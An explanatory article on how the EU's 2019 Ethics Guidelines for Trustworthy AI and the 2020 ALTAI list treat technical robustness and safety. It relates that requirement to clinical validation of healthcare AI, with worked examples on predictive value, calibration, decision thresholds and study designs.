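# The EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI: technical robustness and safety in healthcare systems

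## What are the Guidelines, and what does it mean to validate a clinical AI system?

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (the Guidelines) are a voluntary framework for developing and using artificial intelligence. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that advised the European Commission, published them on 8 April 2019. The Guidelines list seven requirements for AI systems. The second, technical robustness and safety, concerns whether a system reliably behaves as intended and how the people responsible for it prevent or minimise harm.

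The Guidelines cover every sector. Medicine already had its own methods for checking whether a test or treatment works, and anyone assessing whether a hospital's AI system meets the requirement for technical robustness and safety has to draw on them.

### The expert group and its text

In April 2018 the Commission presented a European strategy for AI, partly to ensure an adequate ethical and legal framework. On 14 June it appointed 52 experts from academia, business and civil society, chosen from nearly 500 applicants, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The experts were to write a set of ethics guidelines first, then a second document with recommendations on policy and investment.

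Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The members came from 28 countries. Industry had seats because companies would apply the text voluntarily, and the rules of procedure called for consensus so that no camp could impose its views. The group had six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it, a timetable that some members criticised.

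The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The draft lists the group's members with their affiliations, which include Google, SAP, Airbus, the drug maker Bayer, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the European Trade Union Confederation, but no hospital or medical association. It sets out two components of trustworthy AI (an "ethical purpose" and technical robustness), five principles and ten requirements, with robustness and safety as separate requirements.

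The European Commission's official page for the text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), reports that a six-week consultation on the draft drew more than 500 comments. Many commenters objected that the draft conflated law and ethics, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. According to Smuha, the group asked a small legal task force to clarify the distinction, and split the draft's first component in two, so that a trustworthy system must be lawful, ethical and robust. Commenters also wanted to know what to do when two requirements conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. It states that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, nobody should develop or use the system in that form.

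In the draft Guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence announced tailored assessment lists for four uses of AI, the first of them diagnosis and treatment in healthcare. The final text has no such list, so hospitals and makers of medical software received the same general questions as banks and retailers. The group returned to healthcare in its last document, from July 2020, but the European Commission describes that document as dealing with how to carry out the policy and investment recommendations in particular sectors, rather than with the seven requirements.

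All the members signed the final Guidelines, and none used their right to attach a dissenting opinion. They agreed on the document as a whole, but according to a note on its first page, not every member agrees with every statement in it.

The European Commission responded on the day of publication with a communication to the European Parliament and other EU bodies, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Commission welcomed the group's work as "valuable input for its policy-making", supported the seven requirements and invited organisations to try the assessment list. The trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and led to a revised questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020.

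### Components, principles and requirements

The Guidelines run to 41 pages and move from the abstract to the concrete. Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, sets out the structure. Trustworthy AI has three components, which should hold throughout a system's life:

- It is lawful, complying with all applicable laws and regulations.
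- It is ethical, adhering to ethical principles and values.
- It is robust, from both a technical and a social perspective, because AI systems can cause harm even when everyone involved means well.

The first chapter derives four principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means that people should be able to find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, how it reaches its decisions. The draft had also listed beneficence, the duty to do good, which Smuha counts among the points the members argued over most.

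From the principles the second chapter derives the seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep control of the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attack, has a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, and is accurate, reliable and reproducible.
3. Privacy and data governance: those in charge protect personal data and look after the quality of the data and access to them.
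4. Transparency: it is possible to trace how a system came to a result and to explain that result, and users know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system is free of unfair bias and accessible to people with disabilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the assessment takes in effects on society, on the environment and on future generations.
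7. Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people it has harmed can obtain redress.

Robustness therefore appears at two levels in the Guidelines. As a component of trustworthy AI, it includes the social setting of a system. The second requirement, technical robustness and safety, is the narrower, more technical part. In reply to critics who held that only people can deserve trust, the group added a passage explaining that "trustworthy AI" covers the system together with the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use it, rather than software alone. In a hospital, these people include the nurse who receives an alert and the manager who decided to buy the software.

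The third chapter turns each requirement into questions, mainly for developers and deployers. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital, that uses an AI system in its work.

The Guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission had asked for a non-binding text, and a Commission expert group has no power to make law in any case, as Smuha points out. The Guidelines are also not the Commission's official position, since the group alone is responsible for the content. The group warned that a completed assessment list is not evidence of legal compliance. A hospital could answer every question to its own satisfaction and still breach data protection law. Binding rules have come from other sources, most recently the EU's 2024 AI Act.

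Because the Guidelines cover all sectors, they cannot go into detail on any of them. The group suggested that a sector-specific approach may be needed in addition to the general one, and it contrasted systems that recommend music with systems that propose critical medical treatments. The European Commission made the same point by comparing an unsuitable book recommendation with a misdiagnosed cancer, and concluded that systems recommending books could be supervised less strictly. Neither document specifies how much evidence should support a system that might miss a cancer, so readers have to turn to clinical research for that.

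### The vocabulary of clinical validation

Most clinical AI systems belong to one of three kinds. Image-reading systems detect signs of disease in X-rays, scans, photographs of the retina or slides of tissue. Risk-prediction systems use data from a patient's record, such as age, blood results and pulse, to calculate the chance of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text such as record summaries, draft letters and answers to clinical questions. The standard performance measures suit the first two kinds best because their output is a yes, a no or a number, which an evaluator can compare with the patient's actual diagnosis or outcome. With a free-text answer, someone first has to judge whether it is right.

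Software with a medical purpose usually counts as a medical device in the EU and needs a CE mark before it goes on sale. With this mark, the manufacturer declares that the device meets EU legal requirements, now mainly those of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent certification body must check this before the manufacturer can apply the mark.

"Validation" can mean several things. The International Telecommunication Union's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023) distinguishes algorithmic validation, in which evaluators run the model on stored data, from clinical validation, in which they study the whole system in use with patients and staff. A working group of the Union and the World Health Organization prepared the document as guidance, and following it does not replace regulatory approval.

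Developers build a model from development data. They use most of these data for training, in which the model picks up patterns, and the rest for tuning, in which they compare versions and choose settings. Test data are cases that they have kept out of both. The separation matters because a model can latch on to accidents of the cases it was trained on, and its score on those cases will then flatter it. (Engineers often call the tuning data a "validation set", which has nothing to do with clinical validation.)

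Every test case also needs a correct answer, the "ground truth", to compare the output with. This may be a laboratory result or the verdict of experts. For experts' verdicts, ITU advises evaluators to find out how many experts there were, what experience they had and how they settled disagreements. Poor ground truth makes all the performance figures calculated from it unreliable.

Suppose that 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 100 of them have, with these results:

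| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the system | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Cleared by the system | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people the test flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, here 810 out of 900, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill, here 90 out of 180, or 50%.

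The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were ill and the test had the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 8%. A test that is useful in a specialist clinic, where many patients have the disease, can therefore produce mostly false alarms in a screening programme. For diagnostic tests, ITU recommends publishing all four inner cells of such a table, known as a confusion matrix. It also recommends separate figures for patient groups that were scarce in the training data, because the system might do worse on them and a good overall average can hide this.

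Many systems give a score instead of a yes or no, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more ill people but also flags more healthy ones. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (ties count as half), so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged. The AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms a ward will get, because that depends on the threshold and on how many patients are ill.

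Internal validation tests the model on unseen cases from the same source as the development data, such as scans the developers set aside from the same hospital. External validation tests the finished system on patients from places or times that supplied none of its development data. ITU considers external validation critical for every health AI model, but does not treat testing in new places and testing at new times as equivalent. New data from the original hospital can show only whether performance is holding steady there. To show that the system will work elsewhere, evaluators need data from the kinds of hospitals and patients it is intended for.

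All of this can take place on a computer with old records. A reader study also involves the user. Clinicians do the task on test cases with and without the system, and the investigators compare the results. The study measures how well clinician and software perform together, which may be better or worse than the software alone.

In a prospective study, investigators write the plan first and then follow patients through their care, before the outcomes are known. Retrospective studies use records of patients whose outcomes have already happened. Prospective studies can reveal problems that do not show up in tidy records, such as measurements that arrive late or alerts that staff ignore.

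A randomised controlled trial adds a comparison by randomly assigning participants to receive care with or without the AI system. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar on average in all other respects, so a clear difference in outcomes suggests that the system caused it. The investigators should specify in advance which outcomes they will count, so that they cannot pick the most favourable ones afterwards. They should also record the software version, because the trial tests only that version.

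ITU calls the randomised trial the benchmark of clinical studies because its design helps to minimise bias and increase confidence in the findings. It also warns that good accuracy does not necessarily lead to better outcomes for patients. For example, a system might correctly recognise sepsis an hour after the doctor has started treatment, which would count towards its sensitivity but not help the patient. For some tools, particularly those that pose little risk, the working group would accept a well-designed prospective study without random allocation, provided that it has a relevant comparison, a meaningful outcome and systematic reporting of safety problems.

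## What do the Guidelines ask for under technical robustness and safety?

The Guidelines set out technical robustness and safety in about a page of general prose, using almost none of this clinical vocabulary. An opening paragraph defines the requirement, and four parts follow: resilience to attack and security, fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. Each part has its own questions in the 2019 pilot assessment list.

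### The opening definition

The requirement is closely linked to the principle of prevention of harm. Developers should take a preventative approach to risk and build systems that reliably behave as intended. They should minimise unintentional and unexpected harm, and prevent unacceptable harm. The Guidelines do not define "unacceptable". In a hospital, the term might cover a lethal dose recommendation, which the software should never be able to make, but not the false alarms that every screening programme produces, which staff can only try to keep rare.

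All this should still hold when the operating environment changes or when other agents, human or artificial, interact with the system adversarially. For example, a hospital that replaces its scanners changes the environment of its image-reading software, and someone who tampers with a scan to produce a false diagnosis is an adversarial agent. The definition also requires protecting people's physical and mental integrity.

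The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence treated robustness and safety as separate requirements in its draft. Robustness covered attacks, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility and the fallback plan. A short paragraph on safety covered whether a system does what it is supposed to do without harming users' physical integrity, resources or the environment. The final text merges the two requirements and adds mental integrity to the safety concerns listed in the draft. The merger suits medicine, where a system can be technically sound and still unsafe. For example, an alarm that is usually right may go off so often that nurses stop responding to it.

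### Resilience to attack and security

The Guidelines note that AI systems, like all software, have vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit. Attackers may target the data, for instance by planting false examples for the model to learn from (data poisoning). They may also target the model itself, whose inner workings may leak, or the software and hardware it runs on. A successful attack can change the system's decisions or shut it down. In its draft of the Guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence mentions that slight alterations to the input can make a neural network mistake a school bus for an ostrich.

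This part also covers accidents, since unexpected situations can corrupt data without any malice. Because even a system that works correctly can be misused, developers should consider unintended applications, including "dual use", in which a tool built for a good purpose is also used for a harmful one.

The pilot list includes questions on whether the organisation has assessed the forms of attack to which the system could be vulnerable and verified how the system behaves in unexpected situations and environments. The question on dual use goes furthest, because its suggested preventive measures include not publishing the research or not deploying the system. The pilot list omits a useful question from the draft about which possible attacks the developers could mitigate. A hospital would have learned from an honest answer which attacks the developers could not mitigate.

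### Fallback plan and general safety

A fallback plan takes over when the AI system runs into problems. In the Guidelines' two examples, the system switches from a statistical procedure to a rule-based one, or asks for a human operator before it continues. If blood results are missing, a ward's sepsis system might switch from its model to a simple points score based on pulse, temperature and breathing rate. Image-reading software might pass a blurred photograph to a specialist instead of grading it.

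For general safety, the system should do its job without harming living beings or the environment, and the people responsible for it should set up processes to assess its risks. How many safety measures it needs depends on the size of the risk, which according to the Guidelines depends on the system's capabilities. This leaves out how the system is used, which matters a good deal in medicine because the same model poses different risks when it sorts a waiting list and when it decides who goes home from an emergency department. The pilot list corrects for this omission because it includes a question about the level of risk in the specific use case.

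The list's most practical questions concern failure. Organisations should estimate what would happen if the system gave wrong results, became unavailable, or gave socially unacceptable results, such as discriminatory ones. They should then define thresholds that trigger the fallback plan, decide who is in charge of it, and test it. A study of accuracy can easily miss unavailability because it counts only the cases the system processed. The list also covers the likelihood and severity of harm to users and third parties, and whether the organisation has considered an insurance policy.

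The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had listed the same three kinds of failure in its draft, so this core of the requirement changed little during the consultation. However, the group moved the fallback plan out of robustness and combined it with safety. Both versions also contain a separate passage on design that calls for a fail-safe shutdown mechanism and a way to resume operation after a forced stop.

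### Accuracy

The Guidelines define accuracy as a system's ability to make correct judgements, whether in classifying information or in making predictions, recommendations or decisions. A high level of accuracy is especially important where a system directly affects human lives, as most clinical AI does, but the Guidelines do not specify the level required.

In the draft Guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence defined accuracy as an AI's "confidence and ability" to classify information correctly. Confidence and ability are different, since a system can be very confident and wrong. The final Guidelines drop confidence from the definition and state separately that when a system cannot avoid occasional errors, it should be able to indicate how likely they are. For a risk-prediction system, this comes close to what statisticians call calibration, the agreement between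 predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated system gives a group of patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20% of them develop it.

The pilot list's questions on accuracy begin with what level and definition of accuracy the use case requires. The next questions cover how the organisation measures accuracy, what harm inaccurate predictions would cause, and whether it can tell when the system is making an unacceptable number of them. This order resembles the planning of a diagnostic study, in which investigators decide what performance would be good enough before they look at the results, but the list does not require anyone to set the level in advance. A manufacturer could therefore measure accuracy first and then declare the result sufficient.

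The questions on accuracy also don't call for testing on unseen cases. The draft addressed this under data governance, where the group warned that images of the same person must not be in both the training and the test data, because this would disqualify the test. The final text leaves this warning out, and the omission matters in practice. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* (Amram, Cignoni and colleagues, 2022) works through the revised questionnaire for a tool that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. It describes the tool's accuracy as the share of training samples classified correctly, which overstates how well the model performs on new cases.

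### Reliability and reproducibility

The Guidelines call an AI system reliable if it works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations. An AI experiment is reproducible if it shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions. The Guidelines suggest replication files, which retrace each step of development from the first data collection to the results.

A system can have either reliability or reproducibility without the other. Software that misreads every image from a new brand of scanner in the same way each time is reproducible but unreliable. A language model may summarise a patient's record correctly ten times in ten different wordings. An evaluator then has to decide, without help from the Guidelines, what counts as the same behaviour.

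The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence mixed reliability and reproducibility in its draft, where reproducibility was meant to guarantee consistent results "across different situations, computational frameworks and input data". The final definitions are clearer. However, the draft also said that trustworthiness requires independent evaluators to be able to confirm and reproduce the accuracy of results, and this part of the final text does not mention independent evaluation. Outside scrutiny comes up mainly under the seventh requirement, accountability, in connection with audits.

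The most informative pilot question for a hospital is whether the organisation has processes to describe when the system fails in certain types of settings. A good answer would name the settings, such as portable X-ray machines or patients under 18, so that a buyer could check them against its own wards. Other questions ask about a strategy to monitor whether the system is meeting its goals, and about documented procedures to test and verify its reliability.

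### Testing and human oversight

The Guidelines discuss robustness again in a later passage on technical methods, which states that "traditional testing is not enough". Software engineers traditionally test a program against a specification of the output each input should produce. Nobody can write such a specification for every possible chest X-ray. The Guidelines add that AI systems depend on context and are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input may not always produce the same output. Some failures may appear only when a system processes sufficiently realistic data.

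The Guidelines say that testing should begin as early as possible and continue throughout the system's life, especially after deployment. It should cover the behaviour of the system as a whole and every component, including pre-trained models that developers adapt from elsewhere. The Guidelines recommend using several metrics and a diverse group of testers. They also suggest "red teams", who deliberately try to break the system, and rewards for outsiders who report faults.

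Under the first requirement, human agency and oversight, the Guidelines call for more testing and stricter governance when people have less scope to oversee a system, provided that all else is the same. They do not specify how much testing is enough. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had tied the amount of testing to the system's degree of autonomy. The new wording shifts the focus to what staff can actually do. Suppose that two hospitals buy the same X-ray software. In one, a radiologist also reads every image, while in the other, the software clears normal images that no doctor will ever see. Under this rule, the second hospital needs more evidence than the first. A doctor who has ten seconds to check each result also exercises little oversight, regardless of the hospital's protocol.

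### The revised list of 2020

More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot of the assessment list, according to the official page for the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). They gave feedback through an online survey, in-depth interviews with selected organisations, and the European AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion forum. According to *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group's website for the online version, the revised list is shorter, has no overlaps, separates legal obligations from recommendations more clearly, and uses fewer adjectives that are open to interpretation. Amram and colleagues count 63 numbered questions, of which 12, most with sub-questions, deal with technical robustness and safety.

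ALTAI regroups the parts of the requirement, giving general safety its own heading and placing fallback plans with reliability and reproducibility. In the 2019 Guidelines, the main question on fallback plans mentioned attacks and other unexpected situations. ALTAI asks for tested plans for errors from any source, and for a procedure to handle results in which the system has low confidence. This procedure is useful in a clinic, where low-confidence results are a more frequent problem than hacking. The new security questions cover certification, whether the organisation has tried to break into its own system, and how long it will supply security updates.

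The questions on general safety and accuracy are in an extract from ALTAI that appears online under the heading *Human Agency and Oversight*. One concerns fault tolerance through "a duplicated system or another parallel system", which may be AI-based or conventional. A second copy of the software keeps the service running if a server fails, but it will make the same mistakes as the first. A conventional risk score that runs alongside the AI system may catch some of those mistakes.

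Another new question is whether the organisation has a mechanism to evaluate when the system has changed enough to merit a new review of its robustness and safety. The 2019 list covered monitoring but had no such trigger. The trigger matters because a review, like a clinical trial, covers only the version examined. ALTAI lets the organisation decide how large the change must be.

The accuracy questions in the same extract are more specific than those of 2019. The data should now be representative of the environment where the organisation will deploy the system, whereas the pilot list covered only whether the data was comprehensive and up to date. Organisations should also consider whether the system's own operation can invalidate the data or assumptions behind its training. For example, when a sepsis alarm works, doctors treat patients early and some of them never develop sepsis as a result,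 so the correct warnings look like false alarms in the records. If the developers retrain the model on those records, it may stop detecting the signs it used to recognise.

A footnote in the extract warns that accuracy is only one performance metric and may not be the most appropriate one. Here the word has its narrow technical sense, the share of all cases that a system gets right. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, the test was right about 90 ill and 810 healthy people, which makes an accuracy of 90%. A useless test that cleared everybody would also be right 900 times out of 1,000. The footnote therefore suggests monitoring false positives, false negatives and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number:

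F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The F1 score is 180 / (180 + 90 + 10), or about 0.64, for the original test and 0 for the test that clears everybody. The score does not count the healthy people a test correctly clears, and it gives equal weight to a missed illness and a false alarm, which few doctors would accept for sepsis or cancer.

Only some of the qualifying words were removed, so organisations still have to judge for themselves what "appropriate levels of stability and reliability" are, and whether they have "properly communicated" the accuracy that users should expect.

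### From the requirement to clinical evidence

Neither version of the list links its questions to the types of study that clinical researchers use. Amram and colleagues begin to do this for their melanoma tool by proposing stress tests for security, redundant software and hardware for safety, sensitivity and specificity alongside accuracy, and documentation detailed enough for outsiders to reproduce the work. The table below extends this approach to clinical AI in general. It splits two pairs that the Guidelines treat together, because the items in each pair need different evidence.

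| Part of the requirement | Clinical question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience to attack and security | Can someone change a result by tampering with the scan, the record or the model? | Attempted break-ins by security testers; tests on deliberately altered inputs |
| Fallback plan | What happens to patients when the system is down or unsure? | Rehearsed outages on the ward; records of how often and how quickly staff took over |
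| General safety | Does care with the system harm patients who would otherwise have been unharmed? | A randomised trial or a prospective study with a comparison group, with harms among the outcomes; incident reports during routine use |
| Accuracy | How many ill people does it miss, how many healthy people does it flag, and do its predicted risks come true? | External validation with a full confusion matrix at the threshold in use, plus a check of calibration; a reader study if clinicians act on the output |
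| Reliability | Does it work with other equipment, in other hospitals, for all patient groups and in later years? | External validation at several sites, with separate results for each group; continued monitoring |
| Reproducibility | Does the same input give the same result, and can outsiders repeat the evaluation? | Repeated runs of one software version on the same cases; an independent team's repetition of the analysis |

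One type of evidence cannot replace another. External validation on stored scans can measure the software's accuracy, but it cannot show what happens to patients during an outage. A randomised trial may find better average outcomes without revealing that the software fails on images from one type of scanner, particularly if none of the hospitals in the trial had that type.

### Thresholds, study designs and the charge of vagueness

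The Guidelines set no minimum sensitivity, no maximum rate of false alarms and no limit on how long a system may be unavailable. They do not mention external validation, prospective studies or randomised trials, or state how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. A manufacturer with one retrospective study and a manufacturer with three randomised trials could both answer yes to the questions on accuracy. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had envisaged an assessment with specific metrics, each with its own key questions and actions, but the final list includes the questions without the metrics.

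Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, complained mainly that the Guidelines were vague. In an article written when they appeared, and partly reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* reports that he told a conference the Guidelines had "no real normative substance" on concrete recommendations and that industry had dominated the work.

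Metzinger's evidence that the vagueness was deliberate comes from other parts of the text, on long-term risks and explainability. His account has some support on long-term risks. The draft had a subsection on them, with a note that the members could not agree. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that two members threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in, and they now appear only indirectly, in a footnote. For technical robustness and safety, the definitions of accuracy, reliability and reproducibility became more precise after the consultation, but the references to metrics, separate test data and independent confirmation of accuracy disappeared. These changes are compatible with pressure from industry, but also with the work of editors who had to cut ten requirements to seven.

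He also argued that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI technology would behave unethically to greater effect. Under the robustness requirement, a system should behave as intended, but whether the intention is good falls under the other requirements. Software that reliably steers patients towards a hospital's most profitable treatments could therefore meet the robustness requirement.

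Bürger, Amann and colleagues (2024), in *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare*, apply the criticism to medicine. They argue that existing frameworks tell developers what to achieve but not how, and that an operational definition is missing, one that specifies the measurements or procedures an assessor can use to tell whether a system is trustworthy. Their example is fairness, for which developers can choose among more than 20 metrics, some of which conflict. Accuracy presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and the AUROC can rank two systems differently. Bürger and colleagues share Metzinger's suspicion that the vagueness served industry, and rely on his account for it. They add that the Guidelines can still serve as a basis for rigorous assessment, and that multidisciplinary teams have used them in this way.

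The assessment list in the Guidelines is not exhaustive, and organisations have to tailor it to each use. This can serve as a reply to Metzinger's charge, although the High-Level Expert Group on AI did not write it for him. The group likewise lets organisations pick the elements of ALTAI relevant to their system and add others. This is a convincing explanation for the lack of numbers, since no single minimum sensitivity would make sense even for two cancer tests. Amram and colleagues note that developers of melanoma tools usually maximise sensitivity at the expense of specificity, since a missed melanoma can kill and a false alarm typically leads to another examination. A test that decides whether a patient has major surgery would need a different balance.

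The reply is less convincing on method. A general text could have required organisations in any sector to set their threshold before testing, test on patients from outside the development data, and publish the result. Tailoring also raises the question of who should do it. In a self-assessment, the developer or the hospital does, and either has an interest in a lenient standard. Amram and colleagues recommend that a board of doctors, engineers and specialists in data protection and ethics interpret the questions, with outside experts where necessary. Bürger and colleagues insist that industry should not write the operational definition alone.

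## How accurate must a clinical AI system be, and how is that shown?

The Guidelines call for high accuracy and an indication of how likely errors are, but give no figure for either. The tolerable number of errors depends on how common the disease is among the people tested and on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Both can differ between hospitals that use the same software.

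### Accuracy and prevalence

Suppose a screening programme tests 10,000 people, of whom 1% are ill, with a system that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The system flags 90 of the 100 ill people. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 495. About 15% of the 585 people flagged are ill.

The system correctly classifies 90 ill and 9,405 healthy people, so its accuracy in the narrow sense is about 95%, lower than the 99% a program would get by always answering "healthy". The table shows the results when a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease, uses the same system on 10,000 people.

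| | Screening, 1% ill | Clinic, 20% ill |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 200 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 82% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 94% |
| Accuracy of always answering "healthy" | 99% | 80% |

Accuracy hardly changes between the two columns, although an alarm is probably false in the first and probably true in the second. The general formula is:

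Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

When a disease is rare, specificity affects the positive predictive value much more than sensitivity does, because so many healthy people could be flagged by mistake. In the screening example, perfect sensitivity would raise it only from 15% to 17%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 48%.

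### Calibration

The positive predictive value is an average over all alarms, but a patient whose score barely crosses the threshold is less likely to be ill than one whose score is far above it. Risk-prediction systems can estimate each patient's risk separately, and if they are well calibrated, this estimate also gives the probability of error that the Guidelines call for. If a patient has a predicted sepsis risk of 5% and the doctor decides against treatment, there is a 5% chance that the patient needed it. If the predicted risk is 30% and the doctor treats, there is a 70% chance that the treatment was unnecessary.

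To check calibration, evaluators group patients with similar predictions and count how many in each group became ill. Here are two models applied to the same 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Risk predicted by model A | Risk predicted by model B | Patients who became ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 10% | 30 (5%) |
| 300 | 20% | 40% | 60 (20%) |
| 100 | 40% | 80% | 40 (40%) |

Model A is well calibrated, while model B doubles every predicted risk, so the hospital expects 260 cases instead of 130. Both models rank the patients in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, and a study that reported only the AUROC would not show the difference. The difference would be obvious on the ward. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, they treat 100 patients with model A and 400 with model B.

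Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 13% of patients had a condition, a model that gave every patient a 13% risk would be right on average but would not help clinicians decide whom to treat. Evaluators also need enough patients in each group, because in a group of 100 with a true risk of 40%, chance alone can easily produce anything from 30 to 50 cases.

### Setting the decision threshold

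To find the right threshold for an alarm, suppose that acting on it brings a benefit B if the patient is ill and does a harm H if the patient is healthy. For a patient with risk p, acting is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the threshold probability p<sub>t</sub>, where:

p<sub>t</sub> / (1 − p<sub>t</sub>) = H / B

A doctor who considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore act from a risk of 10%. The ratio is a value judgement, and developers cannot work it out from their data. They can, however, calculate how well a system performs once clinicians and patients have settled on a ratio. The usual measure is net benefit, which counts the true alarms per person tested and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how bad they are:

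Net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p<sub>t</sub> / (1 − p<sub>t</sub>)

Testing nobody has a net benefit of zero. If a missed case in the screening example is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold probability is 5% and the net benefit is 0.0090 − 0.0495 × 1/19, or about 0.0064. This is worth as much as finding 64 ill people among the 10,000 without any false alarms. If a missed case is only four times as bad, the net benefit is about −0.0034, and the programme would do better to switch the system off. The system breaks even when a missed case is 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm, because it raises 5.5 false alarms for every true one. If a missed case is more than about 940 times as bad, the programme should skip the system and send everybody for further tests.

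Net benefit comes closest to answering how accurate a system must be. At the ratio that applies to its use, the system should have a higher net benefit than acting on nobody, acting on everybody, or following the hospital's current practice. But the calculation assumes that all missed cases are equally bad, which is rarely true of cancers.

A system's apparent quality can change considerably with the threshold, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise different sensitivities for the same software. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports a test of software on 13,896 stored mammograms, 1,254 of them from women with breast cancer. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. With 10 as the threshold, it detected 79.9% of the cancers but also flagged about 9% of the examinations without cancer. At a stricter threshold, set to match the first radiologist's specificity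 of 97.6%, its sensitivity was 68.3%, against 68.6% for the radiologist.

Investigators can guard against this by setting the minimum accuracy before they see any results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial of a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its output. In 900 people with diabetes, its sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% met the targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration.

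### From stored data to randomised trials

Evaluators usually start with stored data and move towards studies in which the system can affect patients. One intermediate step is the silent trial, in which the software processes current patients' data but staff do not see the results. Four reporting standards, each a checklist of what authors should disclose, cover most of these stages.

| Study design | What it can show | What it cannot show | Reporting standard |
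|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Sensitivity, specificity and calibration on past cases | Whether data arrive complete and on time in daily use; what staff do with the output | TRIPOD+AI for prediction models, STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy |
| Silent trial | Accuracy and number of alarms on live data | How staff react; whether patients benefit | TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI, depending on the question |
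| Prospective study with users | How staff use the system, what goes wrong, how much time it takes | Whether the system caused a change in outcomes, unless there is a fair comparison group | DECIDE-AI for small, early studies |
| Randomised trial | The system's effect on the outcomes measured | Rare harms; effects that appear after the trial; the performance of later versions | CONSORT-AI |

The reporting standards set no minimum performance, so a study can comply with every item and still describe a system that performs poorly. They do help a hospital see what a study has left out. CONSORT-AI, for example, calls for trials to report the software version, how staff and software interact, and an analysis of the system's errors. Neither DECIDE-AI nor CONSORT-AI covers large prospective comparisons without random allocation, so researchers running these studies have to rely on general guidelines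 for observational research.

Breast cancer screening has examples of nearly every step. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that a doctor diagnosed before the next round was due. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran software on the earlier screening mammograms of 429 women with such cancers, and two radiologists assessed whether it had marked the right place. This design can show that a cancer was detectable, but not whether a radiologist would have acted on the mark. Because every woman in the study had cancer, it also cannot show how many healthy women the software would have flagged.

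The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD went further by letting AI software affect women's care. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result, as in a silent trial. But if the AI score exceeded a preset limit, the examination went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. The investigators found this triple reading superior to the conventional procedure.

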